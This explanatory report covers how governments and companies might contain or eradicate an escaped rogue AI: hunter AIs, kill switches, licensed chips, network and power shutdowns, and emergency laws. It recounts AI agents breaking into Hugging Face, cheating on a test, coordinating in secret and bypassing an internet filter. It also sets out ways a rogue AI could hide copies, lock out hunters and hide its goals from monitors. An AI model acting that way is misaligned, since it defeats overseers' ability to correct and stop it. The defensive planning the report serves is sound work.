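| 60% | shrinks by 20% | about 440 |
| 75% | halves | about 1 |
| 90% | shrinks by 80% | none |

A protective AI that deleted 40% of a rogue AI's copies every day would be an impressive feat of engineering, but it would still lose if the remaining copies doubled each day. The share it must delete depends on how fast the rogue AI spreads. If the copies quadrupled each day, deleting 75% of them would only keep the number steady.

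Delay also lengthens the hunt, because the number of copies doubles each day before it begins. Each day of delay adds one day to the hunt if the hunter deletes 75% of the copies a day, and about three days if it deletes 60%.

"About 1" in the table is an average, but eradication requires zero copies. If the hunter has an independent 75% chance of catching each copy each day, there is a 38% chance that at least one copy is left after two weeks and about a 0.4% chance after three. So eliminating the last copy takes some extra time but is not a serious obstacle, as long as the hunter can reach it and the defenders keep searching after they stop detecting copies.

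The model overstates how long the rogue AI could keep doubling. After two weeks of unchecked doubling, 10,000 copies would become about 164 million, and there may not be that many computers able to run a highly capable AI. Growth would slow as suitable machines ran out, and a weaker hunter would then be enough. But by then the rogue AI would be running on most of the machines people wanted to save.

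The model assumes that the hunter can reach every copy, which is too optimistic. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 copies are on machines the hunter can't reach, perhaps inside the closed network of a government that refuses to let it in. At *q* = 75%, almost all of the other 9,900 are gone in two weeks, but the 100 would remain even if *q* were raised to 99%.

These 100 copies could also restart the outbreak. If each sends one new copy a day to a machine that the hunter can reach, the number on reachable machines settles at about 50 while the hunt continues. If people then decide the outbreak is over and switch the hunter off, there are more than 10,000 copies again within a week. Gruetzemacher describes a similar scenario, in which a rogue AI hides pieces of its weights on household devices until the emergency measures end.

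### Counter-worms and court orders

People have sent programs to delete other programs since the early 1970s. Creeper was an experimental program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and displayed a teasing message. A second program, Reaper, followed it through the network and deleted it. This was easy because the network was tiny and Creeper had no defenses.

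The Welchia worm of 2003 is a better guide to what a hunter might do on a large network. Another worm, Blaster, was spreading through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Welchia got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's patch. But it searched for new machines so aggressively that its traffic disrupted networks, and many administrators had to treat Welchia as a second infection. Its author had programmed it to delete itself after a certain date, but that did nothing about the congestion before then. A kill switch on Vermeer's vermin likewise wouldn't prevent any disruption they caused before it was triggered.

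The FBI has removed malware from other people's computers with a court's permission. In 2023 it did this with Snake, a program that Russia's security service had allegedly used for spying since 2004. According to CBS News' *FBI takes down Russia's sophisticated 20-year-old malware network known as "Snake"*, an FBI tool called Perseus used Snake's own functions to make it destroy itself. The FBI had worked with companies and victims for a decade beforehand.

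The FBI used an even simpler trick to remove the PlugX malware from computers in January 2025. With help from the French authorities, it gained access to a server that sent PlugX its commands, used the server to identify infected computers, and then ordered the malware to delete itself. PC Gamer's *The FBI used self-destruct on malware infecting over 4,000 US computers* reports that this cleaned over 4,000 machines in the United States. Police forces in other countries cleaned many thousands more, but researchers had estimated in 2024 that PlugX was on about 2.5 million devices.

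In April 2026 the FBI accessed thousands of home and office routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked to steal passwords. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports that the FBI got in the same way the Russians had and replaced their settings with legitimate ones. The owners did not know beforehand. Officials had tested the commands on the affected models, and owners could undo the changes with a factory reset. The hijacking campaign had reached around 120 countries, but the FBI's operation covered only the American part of the network, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*.

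Sality is closer in structure to a rogue AI that has spread. Infected computers pass commands directly to each other, so defenders have no central server to seize. The US Department of Justice and the security company CrowdStrike disrupted it with a "sinkhole", which diverts the infected machines' traffic to computers that the defenders control. A sinkhole can cut the criminals off from the infected machines, but it does not by itself delete the malware.

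The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) describes the latest removal, from 12 November. Gootloader spread through fake legal documents on hacked websites and gave ransomware gangs a way into their victims' computers. Police cleaned 681 of the websites and American agencies removed the malware from more than 100 servers, according to Network Security Magazine's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers*. They announced no arrests.

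These operations show that a government can delete hostile software from thousands of computers without the owners' help, even when a foreign intelligence service put it there. They provide little evidence of what share of the copies a government can delete in a day, which is the number that matters in the model. The FBI's *Gootloader Malware Using SEO Poisoning and Compromised Websites to Gain Initial Access* (2026) gives figures for a related group of attackers. In June 2026 an international operation cleaned 14,971 websites that these attackers had been using, and the notice reports 1,509 sites as still active from April to July. That period began before the clean-up, so the count doesn't show how many sites the operation missed.

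The FBI also had a lot of time, and some of its targets were easy to command or break into. Whoever controlled PlugX's server could send it commands, and the routers still had the vulnerability that the Russians had used.

### A target that changes

The people behind the malware did adapt, over months or years. Snake's makers revised it repeatedly after outsiders exposed it. Police acted against StealC, a password-stealing program, in June 2026 and had to again in the autumn, after its operators had moved partly to a hosting company that shelters criminals. In September 2024 the US Justice Department took down a network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices run by Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese contractor. The company's hackers were still running another of their tools in March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks*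 (2026), and the FBI seized seven more of their domains that October.

Once a hunter deletes the last copy of a rogue AI, no one is left to start again unless some person wants it back, whereas the people who write malware can write more after the FBI deletes it. But a rogue AI could respond to the hunt, perhaps within minutes. It could repair the flaw it had used to enter a machine, as Welchia tried to do, and so lock the hunter out. It could also refuse commands that did not come from another copy, or attack the data centres from which the hunter was working.

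The rogue AI might not even need a plan. Suppose that the hunter deletes 75% of ordinary copies a day, but that 100 of the 10,000 copies happen to disguise themselves better, and it deletes only 40% of those a day. The hunt seems to go very well for the first week, as the total falls to about 440. By then, however, most of the remaining copies are disguised, and their number is growing by 20% a day. Less than four weeks after the hunt began, the total is back above 10,000, and almost every copy is hard to find. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. To avoid this, the hunter would have to improve faster than the copies changed, which brings back Vermeer's problem of how much freedom to give it.

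The rogue AI might also know the hunter's methods in advance. Generous, Cook and Pruet, of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that developers train AI on the practices defenders use to detect malicious behaviour, and on public discussions of how to counter it. They call this "the analog of giving an adversary our war plans". They also doubt that threats would work on a self-preserving AI that did not share human incentives. If they are right, a hunter would not deter such an AI and would have to succeed when people used it.

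They advise preparing dedicated teams and resources before any AI escapes. Some rehearsals have taken place, but they practiced decisions rather than the use of tools. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times. Participants played the US government's most senior security committee and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

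Generous and colleagues also want a computer with no connection to outside networks, on which researchers could study rogue AI in realistic conditions. This would be the obvious place to test a hunter. Researchers could release copies of a hostile model on a few thousand simulated machines, run the hunter, and measure how many copies it deleted each day and how quickly that number fell as the copies changed. Such a test could rule out a bad hunter with little effort. A good result would be harder to trust, because the researchers would have tested the hunter only against a hostile model they were able to build and contain.

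## Shutting down chips, networks and power

Shutting down computers is a cruder defense than using a hunter AI to find and beat every copy of a rogue AI, but no copy can run without chips and electricity, however clever it is. Gruetzemacher therefore argues that people do not need to outsmart a superintelligent system if they can rely on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around.

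Shutdowns could range from stopping one agent to blacking out a continent. Companies already use the smallest kind, but the largest kinds are only ideas, because a shutdown wide enough to reach an AI that had spread would also cut off much of what people need to live.

### Emergency stops inside companies

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure the company adopted after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. They pass anything worrying to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within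 another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Doubt therefore leads to a pause, which is sensible when a false alarm only delays some research but would be a bad rule for a power grid. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring also takes about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to monitor less.

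Stopping a model is now fast. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), OpenAI announced Control Room in November and had already deployed it across its research computers. Every research job has an identity number, and the servers that run the model check that the job may continue before they answer its requests. After a person or a monitor stops the job, the servers can take up to 35 seconds to start rejecting requests, because they briefly reuse a recent permission instead of checking before every request. If Control Room fails, the model's output also stops. Gruetzemacher wants every automatic stop to cut off output when it fails, so that an AI would gain nothing by breaking the switch.

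The alert and the human decision can together take an hour, so the switch accounts for less than 1% of the delay. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI told two members of Congress in September that it was building automated shutdown, intended to act without a human decision in severe cases. That could save the half-hour that responders take, but it would not help with misbehaviour that no monitor had noticed.

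Slow detection was the larger problem in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first note on an unauthorised message board to 12 May. The alert that led OpenAI to begin halting the tests came on 19 July, 68 days later. One team had seen message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what it meant.

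Axios reports OpenAI's claim that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI has since used what it learned from that incident to improve its monitoring, so the claim is little evidence of how the monitors would handle a new trick. Anthropic ran its own monitors ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. They caught eight of the attacks in all ten runs and missed 20 in all ten. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out a further weakness of monitors that read an agent's reasoning, which is that the reasoning a model writes down does not always show its real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

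Other companies sell emergency stops to businesses that use agents. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, has an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes a similar product from the security company CrowdStrike that ends the agent's program, keeps it from restarting and cuts its network access. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

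Even a perfectly timed stop does not undo what an agent has already started. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. The article also cites August guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which says that an emergency control may have to stop the agents' processes and also cut their links to the infrastructure running their models.

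None of these products can shut down a copy of an AI on somebody else's computer. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that tracks agents, said in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet.

### Chips that need a licence

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building an off switch into AI chips. Each chip would run only while it had a valid licence.

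Suppose a chip's licence lasts 30 days. Before it expires, the data centre asks a licensing office for a new one, and the office sends a digitally signed licence. A protected part of the chip checks the signature. If the licence is missing or out of date, the chip stops working. A rogue AI that controlled all the software in the data centre still could not sign a licence for itself. It would have to steal the office's secret key, tamper with the hardware, or get help from the people who hold the key.

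Phones and games consoles already check signatures in a similar way before they start software, and hackers have bypassed many of these checks. Axios reports that versions of the licensing technology also exist, but that the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, launched a product called Sentry on 28 September 2026, which IT Brew describes as hardware-level protection that monitors agents and quarantines those that leave their boundaries. Sentry acts on agents, whereas a licence would stop the chip whatever was running on it.

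How quickly the chips stop depends on how long each licence lasts. If 30-day licences expired on evenly spread dates, half the chips would still be running 15 days after the office stopped renewing them, which is far too slow to contain an escape. With one-hour licences, all of them would stop within an hour. But if the office broke down for longer than that, every licensed chip in the world would stop, including the ones the defenders were using.

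Chips already in use would not have the lock. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and all new chips needed licences, the old chips would provide an eighth of the total after three years. There would still be as many of them as before, and a rogue AI would have good reason to move to them. The think tank also says that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all of them had the mechanism.

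*AI Takeover Failsafes*, an undated online table of last-resort measures, rates off switches in chips as the most durable defence that leaves civilisation intact. It argues that an AI would need its own chip factories to escape them and puts that decades away, but shows no calculation. It also warns that a government could use the same switches to disable legitimate AI for political reasons. Worse, a rogue AI that captured the licensing office could renew the licences for its own chips and turn off everyone else's.

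Licensed chips were still a proposal in autumn 2026, and the American bills on kill switches did not necessarily bring them closer. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to halt them. A developer could presumably comply with something like Control Room, without changing its chips. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in 2025, does concern hardware, but it is meant to show where exported chips are so that smugglers cannot divert them. A chip that reports its location can still run without permission. In Britain, the government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026).

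### Cutting power to data centres

Cutting the power to a data centre requires no new technology. The operator can switch the machines off, and the electricity company can disconnect the building. Vermeer expects this to do less damage than his global options when people know which machines to target, but he doesn't assess it because it is a local measure.

Disconnecting the building from the grid may not stop the machines, though. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to drop off the grid almost at once and switch to their own backup supplies. Grid operators suddenly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand and had to reduce generation to keep the system stable. A government that wanted the machines off would have to stop the backup supply too, either with the data centre operator's help or by sending people into the building. It would also have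 to warn grid operators so they could prepare for the drop in demand.

The data centers that run AI may also hold hospital records, payment systems and the software shops use to order food. Switching off one data center is a serious nuisance, and switching off a whole cloud region could be a disaster.

Gruetzemacher doubts that an emergency would often call for closing just two or three data centres, because the AI would either still be in one or have spread to many. His measures for an AI that has spread assume that it depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, which would not be true of copies hidden on household devices.

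### Turning off the internet

Disconnecting machines from one another would keep a rogue AI from spreading, even if people could not find the machines it was already on. Governments have shut down the internet in single countries. In 2011, Egypt's government cut off almost all of the country's internet for about five days by ordering a handful of providers to disconnect. A global shutdown would be much harder, because no government has that power over the world's providers and the internet has no central point where it could be switched off.

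Vermeer examined three ways the United States might try it at short notice. All three are only proposals. The first would have the large companies that carry the world's long-distance internet traffic stop telling other networks how to reach them. This could make most of the internet unreachable, but the US government would need to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably outside the United States. Automatic systems would detect the disruption and might reverse it. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.

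The second target would be the domain name system, the internet's address book, which turns website names into the numbers computers use. Only 12 organisations operate the root servers at the top of the system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer considers this the more workable option. But other servers keep copies of the address book, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. Worse, a rogue AI could store the numbers and do without the names, which exist for people's convenience.

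The third way would be to disconnect the cables. By one count there are more than 1,500 active internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other. Companies also operate or plan more than 600 undersea cables. Thousands of people at hundreds of sites would have to take part. Vermeer thinks disabling the busiest connections could disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private cables and connections within countries would keep working. He judges a complete physical shutdown impossible in any useful time.

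A partial shutdown of the internet could stop a rogue AI from multiplying quickly, but its existing copies could still work together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI's weights fill one terabyte. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, a new copy takes about two and a quarter hours to arrive. If the shutdown leaves 1% of that capacity, it takes more than nine days. But an instruction of a thousand characters would still take only about a thousandth of a second to send, plus the signal's travel time.

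Losing the internet would harm people more than it would hinder the copies of the AI. Vermeer lists industrial control, finance, public safety, traffic control and military functions among the things that depend on the internet. A shutdown would contain the rogue AI but not remove it from any machine. People would still have to eradicate it, and they would have to organise that work without the network that security companies normally use to send out repairs for hacked software.

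### Blackouts and nuclear pulses

Switching off the electricity grid would turn off many of the household devices that a data-centre shutdown would leave running. Grid operators can already disconnect large areas, but blacking out whole countries to stop an AI is only a proposal. It would also cut people off from medical care, food and water.

A blackout would also leave the AI's weights on the disks, ready to run when the power came back. It might not stop an AI that had its own electricity. *AI Takeover Failsafes* describes an AI with solar panels, batteries and robots to maintain them, and gives a guess, again without a calculation, that this could be possible in 10 to 20 years. If it happened, a blackout would hurt only people. Vermeer's scenario is already close to this, since he assumes a rogue AI that can survive without human maintainers.

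His last resort is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. The weapons exist, but using them this way is hypothetical. The closest thing to a trial was an American nuclear test high above the Pacific in 1962, which put out some street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. That result is little help in predicting how a pulse would affect a modern data centre.

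Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

Covering all of it would take 1,500. Fewer would be needed if a weaker pulse were enough, but nobody knows how strong the pulse would have to be. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse inside about tenfold, and many devices have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer sees no practical way to find out what would break without setting off a real pulse.

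The pulse might spare the rogue AI's computers but wreck the power grid that people need to fight the AI. Large computing facilities are often in buildings that would weaken the pulse, whereas power lines are long wires in the open.

Other nuclear powers might also respond with their own weapons. Vermeer writes that without prior agreement, the launches would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike, and even partner countries would have reason to fear it. He concludes that such an attack may not be viable, and that cutting power to the machines would probably be better where people know which ones to target.

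### Circuit breakers and escalation

Governments would have to choose among these measures quickly. Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, is meant to settle most of that choice beforehand. It sorts responses into three classes by how much they interfere with critical infrastructure. Each class has one set of measures for accidents and another for an AI that is working against people.

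| Class | Limits on infrastructure | Against an adversary | For an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one facility | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, protective AI | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, steps that wait for human approval |
| 1 | Substantial | Splitting or closing networks, denying compute, international action | Shutdowns by regulators, national network splits, emergency control of compute |
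| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Switching off power and production | Shutdowns in several countries at once, separation of infrastructure across borders |

Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers to deal with accidents, and says they should be easy to reset. Nuclear reactors have such a system, which shuts them down when they pass a safety limit. He thinks governments and companies could install circuit breakers for AI now with fairly little political difficulty, because they resemble safety devices that people already accept.

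His idea of escalating against an adversary in steps comes from nuclear strategy. Each step needs approval from a higher authority than the one before, and preparing for this takes far more political effort.

He considers automatic switches generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm could black out a country. But he allows that one with an extreme threshold might be useful if the loss of control had left people unable to give the order. Such a switch would be the most dangerous device in the scheme, since an attacker who learned how to trigger it could make people destroy their own power supply.

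The framework works only if responders can tell an accident from an adversary, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how. The July agents were trying to cheat on a test, but they also broke into other people's computers and coordinated in secret. If responders mistook an adversary for an accident, they would reset the circuit breaker after a quick check and give the adversary a second chance. They might also keep a region's networks closed for weeks because they mistook a software fault for an adversary.

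Gruetzemacher would ideally also set a damage threshold for each class, roughly equal to the damage that its own measures would do. This would guard against panic, but it could make governments act too late. Suppose that an escaped AI has done 1 unit of damage, that the damage doubles every day, and that a shutdown would itself do 64 units. The AI's damage reaches the threshold after six days. Shutting down then brings the total damage to 128 units, compared with 65 if the government had acted on the first day. Waiting makes sense only because nobody knows on the first day whether the damage will keep doubling.

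### Getting rid of the AI before the power comes back

Gruetzemacher insists that people must neutralise the threat before restoring services. After an accident, this may only mean disabling whatever let the systems trigger each other. But a hostile AI may have left hidden copies of itself, and if it is still running somewhere, it may try to deceive or persuade the people searching for it.

He would use hunter/killer AI at this stage, if anyone can build it, whereas Vermeer would send it before restricting the internet. Waiting until after the shutdown keeps the rogue AI from moving between machines, but people then have to get the hunter/killer AI onto machines that are cut off from each other. They could reopen the network one section at a time and search each section before connecting the next. That would be slow, and every day would add to the damage from the shutdown.

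Gruetzemacher suggests a few ways to restart carefully. Computers could start in a "safe mode" that allows only checks until someone has verified that the threat is gone. If people had cut the power but not the networks, they could disconnect the networks before restoring power.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how long this takes. After the break-in, it paused research jobs in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with access to the internet, then examined the jobs one by one. On 18 August, about a month later, many jobs involving its new Astra model were still waiting to move to more secure computers, even though OpenAI was dealing with its own machines and knew where they were.

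### Making a shutdown bearable

The most original part of Gruetzemacher's argument is that preparing for the loss of essential services would indirectly help to control AI. He thinks leaders may refuse to order a drastic shutdown, even a necessary one, if they expect it to kill great numbers of their own citizens. His priorities are supplies of food and medicine, and spare capacity in the power system. He also mentions natural gas, which could be a weak point for cold places in winter.

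A simple calculation shows how this works. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *s* the chance that a shutdown would stop it, *L* the harm if nothing stops it, and *D* the harm from the shutdown. A shutdown is worth ordering if *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *D*, or

*p* > *D* / (*s* × *L*).

Take *L* as 1,000 units of harm and *s* as one half.

| Harm from the shutdown | Probability of a real threat that justifies it |
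|---|---|
| 100 units | above 20% |
| 50 units | above 10% |
| 20 units | above 4% |

An unprepared government would have to wait until it was at least 20% sure, while the AI kept spreading. A government whose food and power reserves had cut the harm to 20 units could act once it was 4% sure.

The same table shows a danger that Gruetzemacher says little about. A government that ordered a shutdown whenever the probability was just above 4% would be wrong about 24 times out of 25. Each mistake would do less harm than before, but there could be many more of them. After several needless blackouts, the public might not accept another. A rogue AI or a hostile country could also fake alarms to bring this about.

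Gruetzemacher expects preparation to also deter an AI from attempting a takeover. A threat to switch off the power is hard to believe if doing so would ruin the country making the threat. If people could survive the blackout, an AI planning a takeover would have to take the threat seriously. The doubts that Generous and colleagues raised about threats apply less to this kind of deterrence, because it relies on making a takeover more likely to fail rather than on the AI's fear of punishment. But it assumes that the AI has something to gain by waiting, and Gruetzemacher notes that a system that knew people would soon replace it might take large risks.

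Governments could justify some of these preparations even if they don't expect an AI takeover. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI accidents may become a normal part of life, because companies are putting unpredictable agents into systems whose parts already interact in ways nobody can foresee. A country that copes well with such accidents would keep more of the benefits of AI, and could overtake one that developed the technology first. Jackson compares preparing for these accidents to civil defence and to the preparations against terrorism after 2001.

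Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He says no state has yet acted on their findings.

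## Laws, emergency powers and agreements between states

A shutdown needs someone with the authority to order it and companies that will carry out the order. If the AI system has spread abroad, foreign governments must also be willing to shut it down. People who see institutions as the main defence therefore put less effort into building cleverer machines and more into laws, emergency plans and agreements made in advance.

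In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, give a practical reason for starting with limits on how a model is used. They argue that nobody yet knows well enough which abilities and tendencies would lead a model out of human control. But people can still decide where to use a model, what tools to give it and what it may do with them. A model that books hospital appointments has to read the calendar but doesn't need to run code on the hospital's servers. Withholding that permission protects the hospital whether the model is hostile or merely faulty.

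They don't expect such restrictions to last without effort, because companies and armed forces gain by giving AI more access. At some point AI systems may have so much access that a single malfunction could cause a loss of control. Solving alignment would not end the danger, because an aligned system can still malfunction. Society would then have to keep that danger in "perennial suspension", and this needs institutions because the work never ends.

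### Who could order a running system to stop

The European Commission has had the strongest of the new legal powers since August 2026. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask a company to reduce a serious risk from a general-purpose model, restrict the model's sale or withdraw the model from the European market. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company normally has at least ten working days to reply before the Commission acts, but officials can skip this step in urgent cases.

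Even a very fast order would only withdraw the model from European customers. The company could still run it on its own computers in another country. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, so withdrawing a product would not have stopped them.

American state laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026 and, as Stix and colleagues note, counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also has a frontier AI law. Neither California's law nor New York's lets an official switch off a running model, and any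 state that wanted that power would have trouble enforcing it against data centres elsewhere.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The reporting deadlines are also long compared with how fast software can spread. Suppose a rogue AI doubles its number of copies every day, and its developer takes all the time the rules allow.

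| Rule | Time allowed for the report | Copies by then, for each original one |
|---|---|---|
| California, imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 2 |
| New York | 72 hours | 8 |
| EU code of practice, escaped model weights | 5 days | 32 |
| California, other critical incidents | 15 days | about 33,000 |

Deadlines like these are better suited to learning from incidents than to containing them, although a frightened company might well contact the authorities sooner. It is also unclear whether such laws would prevent catastrophes at all. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) called their effectiveness uncertain and surveyed 24 American experts to find the most promising ones.

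Governments also have older emergency laws that do not mention AI. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the US president close communication networks after proclaiming a state or threat of war. No president has used it against the internet, and lawyers could dispute whether a rogue AI amounts to a threat of war. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency. However, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). It also criticised the reliance on voluntary commitments from AI companies.

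The British government has put loss-of-control scenarios on its AI risk register, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). China has gone a little further on paper. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. These entries give officials a reason to prepare, but they don't put any preparations in place.

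The campaign group ControlAI has published an amendment to British law on "last-resort powers" over data centres used for AI. Operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before they could restart. Failing to comply would be a crime. According to TechRound, operators would get notice where possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court.

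This is the only one of these measures designed to stop running machines within hours. It is still a proposal from campaigners, and the government has rejected their calls for a kill switch. The right to go to court would do little harm if the machines stayed off while the judges deliberated, but if they stayed on, an escaped AI could have moved to other computers before the hearing. The power would also apply only in Britain, and most of the world's large AI computers are in the United States.

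### The accord, the channel and the pauses

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An auditor might find a weak safeguard before an AI system exploited it, but if a system escaped, the accord would give nobody outside the company any power to act.

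Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel to China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, according to Axios. The United States could use the channel to tell China within minutes that an attack on Chinese power stations came from an escaped AI and not from the American military, though the message could not shut the AI down.

AI companies can stop their own systems within hours, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around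 an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported.

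The pauses are good evidence that companies will sometimes slow down for safety. But OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, and each company judged for itself when it was safe to resume. The public also cannot rely on a promise to pause next time. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The size of the lead matters because a two-week pause would use up about a sixth of a three-month lead but all of a two-week lead.

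### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Even if officials had every power they wanted, they would still need to know what they were fighting. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers, shows how much depends on knowing this. About 50 people took part in four runs, which began in spring 2025. Seventeen were current or former members of the US government, and most of the others were analysts. Smith and colleagues published the results in October 2025.

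Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack had hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people were dead in Los Angeles, other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second turn was set a week later. The organisers confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world, had begun to take over factories, and did not communicate with anyone.

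The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed:

- If China had done it, they saw an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would keep China from moving elsewhere, for instance against Taiwan.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks.

The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help in closing networks. A wrong guess in the first week about who was responsible could therefore start a war with the country whose help mattered most. Participants in every run wanted the government to invest in faster ways to identify the source of AI attacks. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres the attacker might have taken over, strengthening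 military communications and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

The real break-in of July 2026 suggests that a week of uncertainty is realistic. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). This was a fairly easy case because nobody had died and the agents ran on the systems of a company that could look up what they had done.

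Once the participants knew they faced a rogue AI, many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively because it had already spread so far. All four groups wanted to counterattack but did not know how. They suggested measures ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted backups for essential services and a way to shut down particular machines rather than all of them. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks that officials would use to organise these measures.

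The two groups that discussed the public's role could not agree on what to ask civilians to do. Some participants wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that crowds would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

All four groups also asked for a back channel to China about rogue AI, set up before a crisis. The channel Washington announced in September 2026 could meet that request if both sides use it to rehearse as well as talk. Their other requests are harder to judge from a game, because participants described what they wished they had and nobody tested whether it would work. The organisers also told participants the truth at the start of the second turn, and a real president might never get such a clear answer.

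### What emergency plans lack

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found similar gaps in governments' and companies' preparations. It found that the world relies on AI developers to detect a loss of control in their own systems. Independent evaluators check relatively little of this work. Open models may have no developer monitoring them.

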